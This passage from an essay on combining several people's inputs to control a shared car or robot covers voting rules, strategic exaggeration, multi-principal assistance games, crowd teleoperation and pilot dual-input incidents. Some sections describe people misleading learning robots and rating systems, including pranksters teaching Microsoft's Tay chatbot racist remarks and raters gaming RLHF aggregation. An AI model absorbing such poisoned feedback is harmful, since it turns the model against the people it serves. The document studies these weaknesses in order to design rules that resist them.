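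C stayed honest only because the scale went no higher. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, note that people whose ideals are far from the ends of the scale have the most room to exaggerate. They also note that if each person has a single ideal and equal weight, the equilibrium outcome is the median of people's true ideals and a set of fixed extra points. These points are evenly spaced along the scale, and there is one fewer of them than there are people. For our three occupants, the extra points are 70 and 100, so the outcome is 100, the median of 70, 90, 100, 100 and 130.

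The ends of the scale therefore affect the result. If the car accepted statements down to 0, the extra points would be about 43 and 87. B and C would both state 130 and A would state 10. The outcome would be 90, so an engineer who extended the dial that far without much thought would have given A the decision.

The worst-loss rule is just as easy to exploit. It picks the midpoint between the slowest and fastest stated speeds, so A can move the result from 110 to 90 by stating 50.

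One possible defence is to drop the highest and lowest statements before averaging, as figure skating sometimes does with judges' scores. With three people, this leaves the median. With five, exaggeration can still work, because if two riders both state 40, the car drops one 40 and counts the other. In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) proved that when groups can coordinate, everyone except perhaps one person still states an extreme, unless the rule drops everything but the middle value. In their laboratory experiments with groups of five, people misstated their wishes about as much whether or not the rule dropped the highest and lowest statements.

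### Why the median resists it

If the car uses the median instead, honest answers give 100 km/h. A gains nothing by stating 40, because the median of 40, 100 and 130 is still 100. A can change the result only by stating more than 100, and C only by stating less than 100, and either change moves the speed further from what that person wants. B already gets their ideal speed. A rule like this is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misstating a preference.

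The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which other rules have this property when preferences are single-peaked. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) and Renault and Trannoy explain, Moulin considered rules that look only at people's stated ideals, treat everyone alike and never pick an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it takes the median of the stated ideals and a set of fixed points, again one fewer than the people. The designer chooses the points in advance. With three occupants there are two:

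| Fixed points (km/h) | Result for ideals of 90, 100 and 130 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 130 | 100 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 40 and 40 | 90 | Takes the slowest stated speed |
| 110 and 110 | 110 | Drives at 110 unless all three want to go slower or all three want to go faster |
| 130 and 130 | 130 | Takes the fastest stated speed |

A designer who thinks carsick passengers deserve extra protection can therefore bias the rule towards slow driving without giving anyone a reason to lie. Fixed points of 70 and 100 would produce the same speed as the exaggeration game, but with honest records. Groups can't gain by lying together either, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of the field.

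All this depends on single-peaked preferences. In the ferry example, C wanted 130 most but preferred 90 to 100. If C states 90 instead of 130, the median falls from 100 to 90, and C is better off. The lie is risky if C doesn't know what the others want. If B had also stated 130, C would have reached the ferry by being honest. In a family car, C probably knows enough about the others to lie safely. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much a person must know to do this under median rules when preferences aren't single-peaked.

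*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) recommends the median for resisting manipulation, but also warns that medians taken issue by issue can be inconsistent when the quantities are linked. Suppose three people divide a car's heating power among three seats. One proposes 50%, 50% and 0%, another 50%, 0% and 50%, and the last 0%, 50% and 50%. The median for each seat is 50%, which adds up to 150%.

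### How people use the two rules

Puppe and Rollmann tested both rules on 120 people in groups of five in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (2021). Each group divided 100 units of money among three projects. The researchers gave every participant an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group came to it. Half the groups used the mean, and half used medians scaled to add up to 100.

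Only about 6% of statements were honest under the mean rule. When participants didn't know one another's ideals, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, so people quickly learned to lie. Under the median rule, 19% of statements were honest, which is still surprisingly low. The scaling gave a few participants a chance to gain by lying, but none of them found it. Most of the rest could lie without changing the result, and many did. Some said afterwards that they had tried to irritate the other participants.

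A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to lie but doesn't give people a reason to be honest. The groups using the median still earned more on average, so the pointless lies did little damage at the time. They could do more damage in a car that saves stated preferences. Under the median, C can state anything from 100 to 130 without affecting the speed. But if C carelessly states 105, the car will later drive too slowly when C travels alone.

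### When every rule rewards lying

Choices such as routes don't fit on a line, and a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 applies to them. It covers any procedure for making a joint choice, whether people vote, push a robot arm or shout, provided that at least three outcomes are possible, chance plays no part, and people may have any preferences. Under any such procedure, either one person can always get the outcome they want, or someone will sometimes have no action that is best whatever the others do. That person has to guess what the others will do and adjust to it.

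The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, is about voting rules that are strategy-proof, meaning no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. If people can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, every strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship. In 1978 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that use chance. The only strategy-proof ones are, roughly, lotteries over rules under which one person chooses or only two outcomes are possible. For example, letting a randomly drawn person decide is strategy-proof, because whoever is drawn does best by being honest.

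In the earlier minibus example, route Y beat X by 7 Borda points to 6, but the three riders who prefer X can change the result by lying about their rankings. If one of them moves Y to the bottom of their list, Y drops to 6 and ties with X. If two do, X wins.

These theorems don't apply to every decision in a car. A majority vote is strategy-proof when there are only two routes, and the median is strategy-proof when preferences over speed are single-peaked. The theorems also assume that influence costs nothing. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an operator who can pay people for particular actions can learn how much more they value one action than another, even if they adjust to the payments only gradually. Payments might suit strangers sharing a taxi, where C could pay part of A's fare in return for a faster ride. They would be awkward in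 a family, and they favour whoever has more money.

### Several people teaching one robot

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues applied Gibbard's result to robots that learn from people. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot has the same goals as the one person it works for but doesn't know at first what they are, so the person has good reason to teach it well. When a robot tries to maximise the total reward of several people, each person cares only about their own reward and can gain by misleading the robot.

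In their first model, everyone demonstrates a task, and the robot estimates what each person wants, combines the estimates and acts. Person h's payoff is

U(h) = α × V(h's own demonstration) + (1 − α) × V(what the robot does afterwards)

V is how good the robot's behaviour is for person h, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is how much h cares about the demonstration itself. Fickinger and colleagues proved that when α is small enough, only two kinds of deterministic procedure give each person a demonstration that is best whatever the others do. Either one person chooses the robot's behaviour, or the robot only ever chooses between two behaviours.

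They then simulated someone misleading a robot on a 5-by-6 grid. Two people each gave one demonstration. The robot pooled them and used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to find one set of weights on three features of the squares. The second person's true weights were 0.9, 1 and 0. They did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person cared only about the first feature. But when the first person cared only about the third feature, which the second didn't value, the second did better by demonstrating a path they would never have taken for its own sake.

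The lie follows the same arithmetic as A's. The robot tries to match the average features of the demonstrations. To steer that average, a person multiplies the features they want by the number of people and subtracts the features of everyone else's demonstrations. For A, this gives 3 × 90 − (100 + 130) = 40. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows that a computer can work out such lies quickly even for complicated tasks, so the difficulty of calculating them doesn't protect the robot.

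### When honest choices reveal too little

Even when everyone is honest, a robot can choose badly for a group. In another model, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, people take turns choosing among several options, and the robot later chooses for everyone. The robot sees what they choose but not how much they enjoy it. With one person who never errs, watching and then copying is enough. With several people, the robot's regret (the welfare it loses compared with always making the best choice) grows in proportion to time in some cases.

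An example from the follow-up, applied here to routes, shows why:

| Route | Value to A | Value to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Motorway | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Villages | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A always picks the coast and C always picks the villages, so the car never learns that the motorway is a good compromise. If it settles on either favourite, it loses 0.2 per trip, or 20 over 100 trips. Occasional mistakes by A and C would help, because they would pick the motorway by mistake more often than the route they like least.

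Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't picked it before, so that the robot learns more than each person's favourite. Impatient people then choose their best option first, their second-best next and so on, which reveals their rankings. The robot gives more points to options picked earlier and makes its final choice by a lottery weighted by points. After each round, there is also a small chance that it stops and picks at random. With M options, the distortion grows no faster than the square root of M log M. This formula leaves out a constant factor, so we can't use it to work out how well the method would do with three routes.

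### Making lies expensive

People are more honest when they have to live with the consequences of their demonstrations. Suppose A values the coast at 0.5, the motorway at 0.4 and the villages at 0.1. The route with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. A knows that B will vote for the motorway and C for the villages. An honest vote for the coast produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to A on average. Voting for the motorway makes it win, which is worth 0.4 to A, so A lies.

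Suppose that A must also travel once on whichever route A votes for. Voting honestly is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to A, while lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so A votes honestly, for the coast.

The follow-up calculates how often this matters with three voters and three options. It assumes that the values a person gives the three options add up to 1 and that every combination is equally likely. One-third of the combinations sometimes give the person a reason to lie when only the result matters. That share falls to one-ninth when the demonstration matters as much as the result, so demonstrating makes two-ninths of the combinations honest. The first paper puts that last figure at one-ninth, but working through the geometry supports the follow-up. These shares describe possible preferences and don't estimate how many real people would have a reason to lie.

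More demonstrations strengthen the effect. In the example, A loses 0.1 for each turn on the motorway instead of the coast, and can gain at most 0.5 from the robot's one final choice. By lying in more than five turns, A would therefore lose more than A could gain. If the robot treats the route A picks most often as A's favourite, A would have to lie in at least half the turns to fool it, so just over ten turns are enough to keep A honest.

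In the follow-up, Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people get enough of their reward through their own actions. They weight the demonstration by β and the robot's later behaviour by 1. They state that if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, any β above M makes every mechanism strategy-proof, because even the smallest lie then loses a person more reward in the demonstration than they could gain from the robot later. For other rewards, the threshold is M divided by the smallest gap between someone's best option and the next best. In their grid simulation, the second person became honest once β passed 100, and total welfare rose significantly.

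Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks, and they faced few consequences for doing so. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. That seems right, although people also write differently at work for reasons that have nothing to do with honesty.

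### Strategic feedback to chatbots

More recent research focuses on the people who rate chatbot answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already noted that pooled comparisons work like a Borda count and so can reward the kind of lie that helped route X.

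Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that two methods designed for raters with different preferences also reward lying. With one of them, a single rater who pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody can, in the worst case, destroy almost all the welfare the group could have had. But with k raters, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, which is a third for A, B and C. This limit follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, since a dictator may be the only person who benefits from the dictator's choice.

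Their compromise estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for every feature. It then picks the behaviour that looks best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per person, so halving it takes about four times as many answers. The guarantee assumes that the machine can adjust every feature independently. The car in the first section can't do that, because its "calm" falls whenever its "pace" rises. The method also comes close to the best welfare only with many raters, so that result doesn't help much with three passengers.

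Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues are more optimistic in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). They assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features, which rules out many of the preferences that the older theorems allow. Under that assumption, letting people vote on each question separately and picking a random person to decide are both strategy-proof. Exaggeration is useless because each person can only say which of two answers they prefer, not how strongly.

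Wojtowicz and colleagues found that ordinary pooled feedback becomes strategy-proof under ideal conditions, when raters answer with perfect consistency and the chatbot faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. This doesn't contradict the Borda result, because their chatbot varies its answers instead of always giving the top-scoring one. Everyone does as well on average as if the chatbot followed a randomly chosen rater on each question.

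The drawback of these rules is that strong feelings count no more than weak ones. In the worst case, the welfare loss from a random decider has no limit, because a majority that barely cares can outweigh a minority that cares strongly. The loss was limited in four sets of real judgments, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. A's carsickness on the winding short cut looks more like the worst case.

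### Would people exaggerate in a real car?

The collegial approach needs lying to have a real downside for the liar, but in a car it usually has little. A needs only a second to enter 40, and because the car drives at the average, A never has to ride at that speed.

The car could discourage exaggeration by trying out each person's stated speed before driving at the mean for an hour. Suppose A's discomfort is proportional to the distance from 90 km/h. Every 1 km/h that A takes off the stated speed moves A's trial 1 km/h further from 90 and brings the mean a third of a km/h closer to it. A therefore gains by exaggerating unless A's trial lasts at least 20 minutes. Three such trials would take as long as the drive itself, and driving at 40 km/h on a motorway is dangerous.

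Even 20 minutes might not be enough. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, A does best by stating 77.5, because a small exaggeration hardly hurts during the trial. The follow-up's threshold has the same weakness because it depends on the gap between the best option and the next best, and the gap between 90 and 89 km/h is tiny.

Cars and robots also tend to act for much longer than people spend teaching them. The result that A stays honest after just over ten turns assumed that the robot would act only once. If it made 100 trips afterwards, it would take over 1,000 turns to keep A honest. A car that keeps learning avoids a sharp break between teaching and acting, but people still lose little by lying as long as it only carries out the average.

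People probably teach the car most honestly when they ride alone. If the car learns A's preferred speed from A's solo rides, A can mislead it only by riding at a speed A doesn't prefer. This comes close to what the collegial mechanism assumes, since only A is affected. But A may want something different when riding with others, and the car should count only trips on which A is a passenger, not the driver.

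It is also unclear whether family members would behave strategically. They care about one another, can talk before touching the controls, and may remember who cheated. But they also know each other's tastes well and travel together often, and in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, participants lied more under the mean when they knew the others' ideals and when they had more practice. An earlier experiment by Carla Marchese and Marcello Montefiori, which Renault and Trannoy describe, found milder misstatement, with results between the honest and strategic predictions.

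No study appears to have measured exaggeration among people correcting a physical robot together. The laboratory participants entered numbers for money and did not know who else was in their group. An experiment with families in a car would need to record each person's preferred speed privately before the trip and compare it with the speed they ask for in front of the others.

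## What happens when several people control a machine at once

So far, A, B and C have told the car what they want and then left it to act. If each had a live control instead, the car would have to combine their inputs as they arrived, and each person would react to what the others had just made it do. This is shared control, in which the inputs of two or more parties together determine how one machine moves. Most of the evidence about it comes from online workers steering a small robot, airline pilots in the same cockpit, and pairs of people operating robots remotely.

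### Five ways to merge live inputs

Suppose that every seat in the car has a lever that springs back to the middle. Pulling it slows the car and pushing it speeds the car up. The further someone moves it, the faster the speed changes. The car is travelling at 110 km/h, and all three occupants move their levers in proportion to how far the car is from their ideal speed. A pulls by 20 units, B pulls by 10 and C pushes by 20. The car could merge these inputs in five ways:

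| Method | What the car does at 110 km/h | Where the speed settles |
|---|---|---|
| Add the inputs | Slows as if one person had pulled by 10 | 106.7 km/h |
| Average them | Slows as if one person had pulled by 3.3 | 106.7 km/h |
| Hold a vote every second | Slows, by two votes to one | 100 km/h |
| Pass everything through | Carries out each input as it arrives | Depends on who acts most often |
| Give one person control | Follows that person's lever | That person's ideal |

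Adding and averaging lead to the same final speed, because in both cases the speed stops changing once the pushes and pulls cancel out. But adding gets there three times as fast here, and each extra lever would make the car jumpier. Averaging avoids this by making each lever weaker as more people board. Adding also makes sense only for controls that raise or lower the speed. If the occupants instead chose a speed on dials, settings of 90, 100 and 130 would add up to 320.

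Conflicting inputs are easier to combine for speed than for steering, because the car can drive at any speed between the extremes. If a tyre is in the middle of the road, and A steers left around it while C steers equally hard to the right, adding or averaging their inputs sends the car straight into the tyre.

### Strangers driving a robot

The most direct comparison of merging rules comes from Legion, a 2011 system that lets a group of strangers operate someone else's computer or robot over the internet. In *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, Lasecki, Murray and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to drive a webcam on wheels into a tea kettle. The kettle was a few feet away, but objects blocked the direct path, and the robot drifted badly to the left.

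The workers watched live video and pressed keys. They earned 5 cents if the group reached the kettle, plus up to 10 cents that depended on how long the run took and how well their key presses agreed with the group's. On average, about three workers were active in any one second. Each rule got ten runs of up to ten minutes:

| Rule | How it worked | Runs completed | Mean time in seconds (standard deviation) |
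|---|---|---|---|
| Single worker | One worker drove throughout | 4 of 10 | 56.0 (12.9) |
| Pass-through | The robot obeyed every key press | 8 of 10 | 205.8 (140.1) |
| Vote | The most popular key won each second, with more weight for workers who had recently agreed with the group | 8 of 10 | 232.4 (110.5) |
| Random controller | A randomly chosen worker drove until they had been inactive for five seconds, and then another took over | 10 of 10 | 165.7 (166.3) |
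| Elected leader | Each second, the worker who had agreed most with the group drove | 10 of 10 | 101.7 (81.0) |

The single worker's fast time is misleading because it covers only the four successful runs, and workers who didn't finish quickly tended to disconnect. For comparison, three students who drove the robot themselves took 46.3 seconds on average.

The two rules that always succeeded gave one worker full control at a time, rather than combining inputs, and let the system replace that worker. Replacement probably explains most of the rise from four successes to ten, since the random-controller rule otherwise works like the single-worker rule. Choosing the controller by agreement instead of at random reduced the mean time by about a minute, a statistically significant improvement. The gap between eight successes and ten is weaker evidence, because two failures placed at random among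 20 runs would both fall under the same rule almost half the time.

To choose a leader, Legion keeps a weight w for every worker and updates it after each one-second window:

w(next) = α × w(now) + (1 − α) × s

The number α, which is less than 1, sets how much past agreement counts. The similarity s compares the mix of keys that the worker pressed with the whole group's mix, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of proportions. It is 1 if the proportions match exactly and gets closer to 0 the more they differ. If 70% of the group's key presses are forward, 20% left and 10% right, a worker who presses only forward scores 0.95 and one who presses only left scores 0.27. Lasecki (2013), in *Crowdsourcing for Deployable Intelligent Systems*, still considered this the most effective method, although each leader's turn typically lasted less than a second.

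In the car, the same formula would put B in charge, because B has the middle preference and is always in the majority. The car would settle at 100 km/h, as it would under the median rule.

### Why voting mixed up people's plans

Voting did far worse on Legion's second task, in which workers copied a table from a photograph of a whiteboard into an online spreadsheet. Lasecki and colleagues tried three rules ten times each. Voting never succeeded, while the random controller and the elected leader each succeeded nine times. Their mean times were 100.0 and 78.2 seconds, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

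Voting failed because it can mix steps from incompatible plans. One worker might fill in the table row by row and another column by column. Either plan works, but switching between them puts numbers in the wrong cells. A spreadsheet also accepts so many keys and clicks that workers rarely choose the same one at the same moment.

Robots steered by vote have this problem at obstacles. Suppose three workers want to pass a box on the left and two want to pass on the right. The robot starts to the left. If two of the three who prefer left are slow to press a key in the next second, right wins by two votes to one, and the robot turns back towards the box. The robot followed the majority each time, but nobody planned that path. The heating example in the last section failed in a similar way, when three sensible medians added up to 150%.

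Some of the difficulty came from using the internet. When Lasecki and colleagues asked workers to type a letter as soon as it appeared, the delay averaged 0.85 seconds. That is nearly as long as a voting window, so two workers' responses to the same event could easily be counted in different votes. People in a car would respond much faster, but they could still change their minds halfway through a manoeuvre, so any vote should be on a complete manoeuvre or route.

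Legion's designers also had trouble deciding what to show the workers. In early experiments, workers could see which key the group had chosen, and they quickly learned to copy it to increase their bonus. The researchers could then learn little from the key presses about where workers thought the robot should go, so they switched to showing workers only whether the robot had last followed them or the group. Several workers emailed to say they had been trying to follow the instructions but the program didn't seem to be responding. Lasecki and colleagues suspected that workers who felt ignored left sooner, though they didn't measure this.

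A might copy C to avoid conflict, even though nobody pays A to agree. The car would then learn the wrong thing about A, as Legion did about its workers. Hiding each person's inputs from the others would prevent this, but C might then think their own lever was broken and push it harder.

Legion can also give its owner permanent priority. In co-pilot mode, the owner's input has so much weight that the owner always leads, and the workers take over only when the owner steps away. Mixing the owner's inputs with the workers' was less successful. When Lasecki and colleagues let workers pick word suggestions while the owner typed, they often disrupted the typing by picking a word too early. Unlike the kettle experiment, these demonstrations did not include repeated runs.

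### Two pilots on the controls

An airliner has two sets of flight controls, but only one pilot should use them at a time. The "pilot flying" steers while the "pilot monitoring" checks the instruments and the other pilot's actions. When both pilots move the controls at once, investigators call it dual input. Aircraft makers combine the two inputs in different ways.

On Airbus aircraft with sidesticks, the two sticks move independently and the computer adds their inputs. FlyByWire's *Lateral Console*, part of the manual for a simulated Airbus, explains that the total is capped at the full movement of one stick. A voice announces "dual input" and two green lights come on. If the first officer pulls back by 60% of the stick's range while the captain pushes forward by 40%, the aircraft responds as if one pilot had pulled back by 20%. If they move their sticks equally far in opposite directions,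 it responds as if neither stick had moved, like the robot arm in the first section.

The Boeing 777's control columns normally move together. According to BEA's *Dual inputs*, an analysis by France's air accident investigators, the columns separate if the pilots apply opposing forces that differ by more than 23 kg. This is designed to let one pilot keep flying if part of the controls jams. Once the columns separate, the aircraft follows the average of their positions. In the example above, this has the same effect as one pilot pulling back by 10%. The columns rejoin automatically when the opposing force drops.

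On the ATR 72, a turboprop, separating the columns takes more force, and the pilots can't reconnect them in flight. Once separated, each column controls only one half of the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. Aircraft with conventional columns like these generally have no warning for when both pilots make inputs at once.

On 5 April 2022, two Air France pilots gave a 777 opposing inputs while approaching Paris in low cloud after a flight from New York. According to FlightGlobal's account of the BEA's final report, the first officer was flying by hand and became concerned about the aircraft's bank, which the first officer's own inputs had caused. At 1,117 feet, the first officer called for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away, and then pulled back harder than necessary. The captain, surprised by how fast the nose was rising, pushed forward,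 probably by reflex.

The pilots' control columns separated five seconds after the go-around began. Both pilots kept making inputs for 53 seconds, and the columns were separated for 12 of those seconds. The nose rose to 24 degrees, compared with about 15 in a typical go-around. Neither pilot knew that the columns could separate, and the captain at first thought that the control had jammed. The captain eventually announced taking control, and the first officer stopped making inputs. They landed safely on a second approach.

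Each pilot's push may have given the other a reason to push harder, much as A and B led each other to state extreme speeds in the last section. Unlike the pilots, A and B knew they were competing.

Two pilots who were both trying to keep their speed down seriously damaged an ATR 72 on its way to Sydney on 20 February 2014 by moving the controls in opposite directions. The wind changed suddenly and the airspeed rose, so the first officer reduced power and raised the nose. The captain feared that the aircraft would exceed its maximum speed and took hold of the controls without saying so. The first officer didn't realise this and pushed the other way, and the two control columns disconnected from each other. According to the BEA, the resulting manoeuvre exceeded the aircraft's load limit and damaged its tail. A cabin crew member who wasn't wearing a seat belt was injured.

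Separations seem to be very rare, but milder dual inputs are more common. After the Paris incident, Air France looked through five years of flight data from its 777s and 787s. It found no other separation, but it did find flights on which both pilots had moved the pitch controls for more than a second, with the monitoring pilot briefly joining in during take-off or just before touchdown. The rate on the 777s in 2022 was 0.4 per 1,000 flights. On the airline's Airbus fleet, it was 0.44.

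The BEA considers these rates comparable, which suggests that linking the columns does little to prevent dual input. However, the 777 figure comes from flight data and the Airbus figure from reports, so the true Airbus rate could be higher. The warning on Airbus aircraft prompts crews to tell the airline what happened. The BEA thinks the aviation community probably underestimates how common dual input is.

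A 2006 Airbus analysis, which the BEA summarises, distinguishes accidental movements, small "comfort" adjustments, and instinctive reactions to something unexpected. Instinctive reactions are larger and last longer. Comfort adjustments usually matter little unless they surprise the pilot flying, who then tries to counter them. A car passenger who slightly changes the speed without telling anyone could cause the same misunderstanding.

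### Saying who has control

Pilots can settle who is flying through a spoken handover, in which the pilot taking over says "I have control" and the other lets go. Airbus sidesticks also each have a priority button. According to AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer*, a pilot who presses and holds the button takes control immediately. Holding it for 30 seconds locks out the other stick, but the last pilot to press and hold always gets control. Airbus teaches pilots to use the button and the spoken calls together.

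On aircraft with conventional columns, the spoken handover is the only safeguard, and the BEA describes it as fragile under stress. In all three incidents it examined, the captain was monitoring and grabbed the controls because danger seemed imminent. Pilots can do this by reflex faster than they can announce it. A spoken handover also can't end a conflict that the pilots haven't noticed, and the Air France captain thought the column was stuck.

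Even a correct call to take control may not stop both pilots from using the controls at once. On 4 April 2022, the day before the Paris incident, an Air Tahiti ATR 72 met a sudden change of wind as it was about to land hard. Both pilots moved the controls for around ten seconds, and kept doing so after the captain had announced taking over.

The warning, the button and the call together worked better on a Jetstar Airbus A321 landing at Sydney on 26 June 2025. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* (2026) reports that the aircraft floated above the runway and drifted left, so the captain ordered a go-around. The first officer was flying, but as the nose rose, the captain instinctively moved the other sidestick. The warning sounded, and the captain pressed the button and said "I have control".

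The handover ended the dual input, but it also interrupted the crew's routine, and they retracted the first stage of the flaps too late in the sequence. Although this did no harm, it shows that changing who is in control takes attention when people have little to spare.

Investigators and manufacturers disagree about whether pilots need a warning. After the 2014 accident, the ATSB (2019) recommended that ATR assess the risk of having limited tactile feedback between the columns and no alert for dual input. ATR replied that pilots can see the columns move and will notice an unusual force. The bureau answered that a pilot can't tell where an unusual force comes from just by feeling it. A pilot who pushes the column forward may feel it move forward, even though the other pilot's input stops the aircraft from responding as expected. On a dark night, each pilot may be unable to see what the other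 is doing. ATR took no further action, and in November 2024 the bureau closed the issue as "not addressed".

The Paris incident supports the bureau's position. The captain had placed a hand on the column to follow the first officer's movements, and still mistook the first officer's force for a jam. A car with several sets of controls should therefore alert everyone when two people are using them at once, rather than rely on people to work it out.

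The priority button would be harder to copy because pilots train to use it, have assigned roles, and both want to land safely. If A and C each had such a button for the car's speed, and the last press won, whoever was more willing to keep pressing would control the speed.

### Feeling the other person's input

Touch looks more useful in experiments with robots. Feth, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Shared-Control Paradigms in Multi-Operator-Single-Robot Teleoperation*, had two people operate one robot in a pointing task and compared them with a person operating it alone. In one version, the two operators were connected only by sight, and in the other they could also feel each other through their controls. A second operator helped only when the two could feel each other.

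This fits how people carry a table together, since each can feel through the table when the other is about to lift or turn. In the Paris incident, the columns linked the two Air France pilots but didn't help them cooperate. One likely reason is that each pilot thought they were flying alone, while people in a joint pointing task know that somebody else is using the controls and expect to feel that person's force.

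Other kinds of touch signal may do less. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation*, Graves, Kong and colleagues (2026) had 16 pairs of people use humanoid robots to lift a plastic crate, turn it upside down and put it back. Each person controlled one robot and saw the crate only through that robot's cameras. If the robots moved differently, the mismatch passed between them through the crate.

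The pairs did the task under four conditions. In one, a glove buzzed on the finger that matched the robot finger touching the crate. In another, the headset played notes. The third condition used both signals, and the fourth used neither. All 32 participants ranked the buzzing above the notes, but the researchers detected no differences between the four conditions in completion time, failures, workload or awareness of the partner.

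The study could reliably detect only differences of about 45% or more in completion time, so it could have missed a real benefit. Practice had a much clearer effect, roughly halving the time for the harder of the two flips over the session. People who often share a machine may therefore coordinate much better than the strangers in a short experiment.

Graves and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Feth and colleagues. From the glove, people could tell what their own robot was touching, but not which way their partner was pushing or how hard. When two people push on the same robot arm, the useful signal is probably the other person's force.

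### Sharing several robots

People who control several machines can avoid conflict by dividing the machines among themselves, though the occupants of a car can't divide up its speed. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Lee and others in which operators either shared a pool of robots or had their own. Operators did better with their own robots, because those who shared a pool risked giving the same robot conflicting goals.

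Patel and colleagues instead let both operators control every robot, which followed the last request it received. Nine pairs of students used tablets to direct nine small robots, and scored points for moving objects to their targets within eight minutes. Each pair did this once without communicating, once with speech and gestures, once with a display of each other's actions, and once with speech, gestures and the display.

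The tablets let a student reserve an object for later, which put a red lock on the partner's screen. The students rated the information they received highest when they had both speech and the display. They understood their partner's intentions best when they could talk but had no display, and worst when they couldn't communicate at all. How hard the work felt did not differ significantly between conditions.

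Following the last request worked in this experiment because the students shared a score and had good reason not to interfere with each other. In the car, A and C could keep overruling each other for the whole trip.

### When people want different things

In nearly all of these studies, people share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it. Legion's workers had all agreed to drive the robot to the kettle, and the pilots all wanted a safe flight. The studies therefore test coordination much more than conflicting preferences.

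Legion's elected leader succeeded because any competent worker would have taken the robot to the same place. That makes giving one person control look better than it would in many shared cars. If C controlled the car, the ride might be just as smooth, but it would still be 40 km/h too fast for A.

Choosing the leader by agreement has the same weakness. To illustrate their rules, Lasecki and colleagues describe a worker who presses only left while the others go forward and right. They suggest that this worker might be confused, malicious or trying a different approach, and the formula gives the worker little weight in every case. That makes sense when everyone wants to reach the kettle, but the formula would also give little weight to an occupant who understood the controls and wanted to go somewhere else.

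Giving control to the more confident person has a similar problem. In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to drive two simulated robots through a narrow gap, for six seconds each. The participants then said which robot had responded with less delay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers analysed the 80 participants who were accurate enough and varied their confidence ratings enough to meet the study's standards.

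The participants worked alone, and the researchers later combined their answers into 3,160 virtual pairs. They then looked at cases in which the two people had faced the same delays but disagreed. Choosing the more confident answer was more accurate than always following the better member of the pair. The benefit was larger when the two were about equally skilled, and when their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. The result is less certain than the statistical test suggests, because each person appears in 79 of the pairs.

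Confidence helps here because one robot really is faster to respond. But A can be certain of wanting 90 km/h and C equally certain of wanting 130 without either being wrong. A rule that follows the more confident person would favour people who express themselves forcefully and give anyone who knew the rule a reason to exaggerate.

Groten (2011), in *Haptic Human-Robot Collaboration*, comes closer to testing a real conflict. Pairs of people moved an object together and had to make joint decisions, and their individual preferences differed more in some decisions than in others. Groten concluded that feeling each other's forces helps partners negotiate their intentions. In some of the situations, Groten specified which partner should dominate, whereas A and C would have to work that out themselves.

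## Who can give orders to a driverless car

Robotaxi companies avoid most of the dispute between A, B and C by not letting any of them set the speed. The company's software drives, and the passengers decide little more than where to go and whether to get out early. But people outside the car give it orders too. A police officer may wave it through a red light, a road crew may close its lane with cones, and a stranger may stand in front of it. The car needs an authority ranking to determine whose instruction prevails when two conflict, and a way to identify who is giving each instruction.

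### Who can do what today

California has more experience with driverless cars than almost anywhere else. By September 2025, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, was making over a million passenger trips a month there and carrying 1.37 million passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. If both figures describe the same month, at least 63% of trips carried only one person, so arguments between passengers are probably rarer than in a family car.

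When people share a robotaxi, the account that booked the ride controls it. If C booked it, C chooses the destination, though A and B can ask the car to pull over and let them out. Payment and presence are both moral grounds for having a say, but here the person who pays controls the route, and being in the car gives the others little more than the right to leave. The rule is crude, but it is quick to apply, and everyone can know it before getting in.

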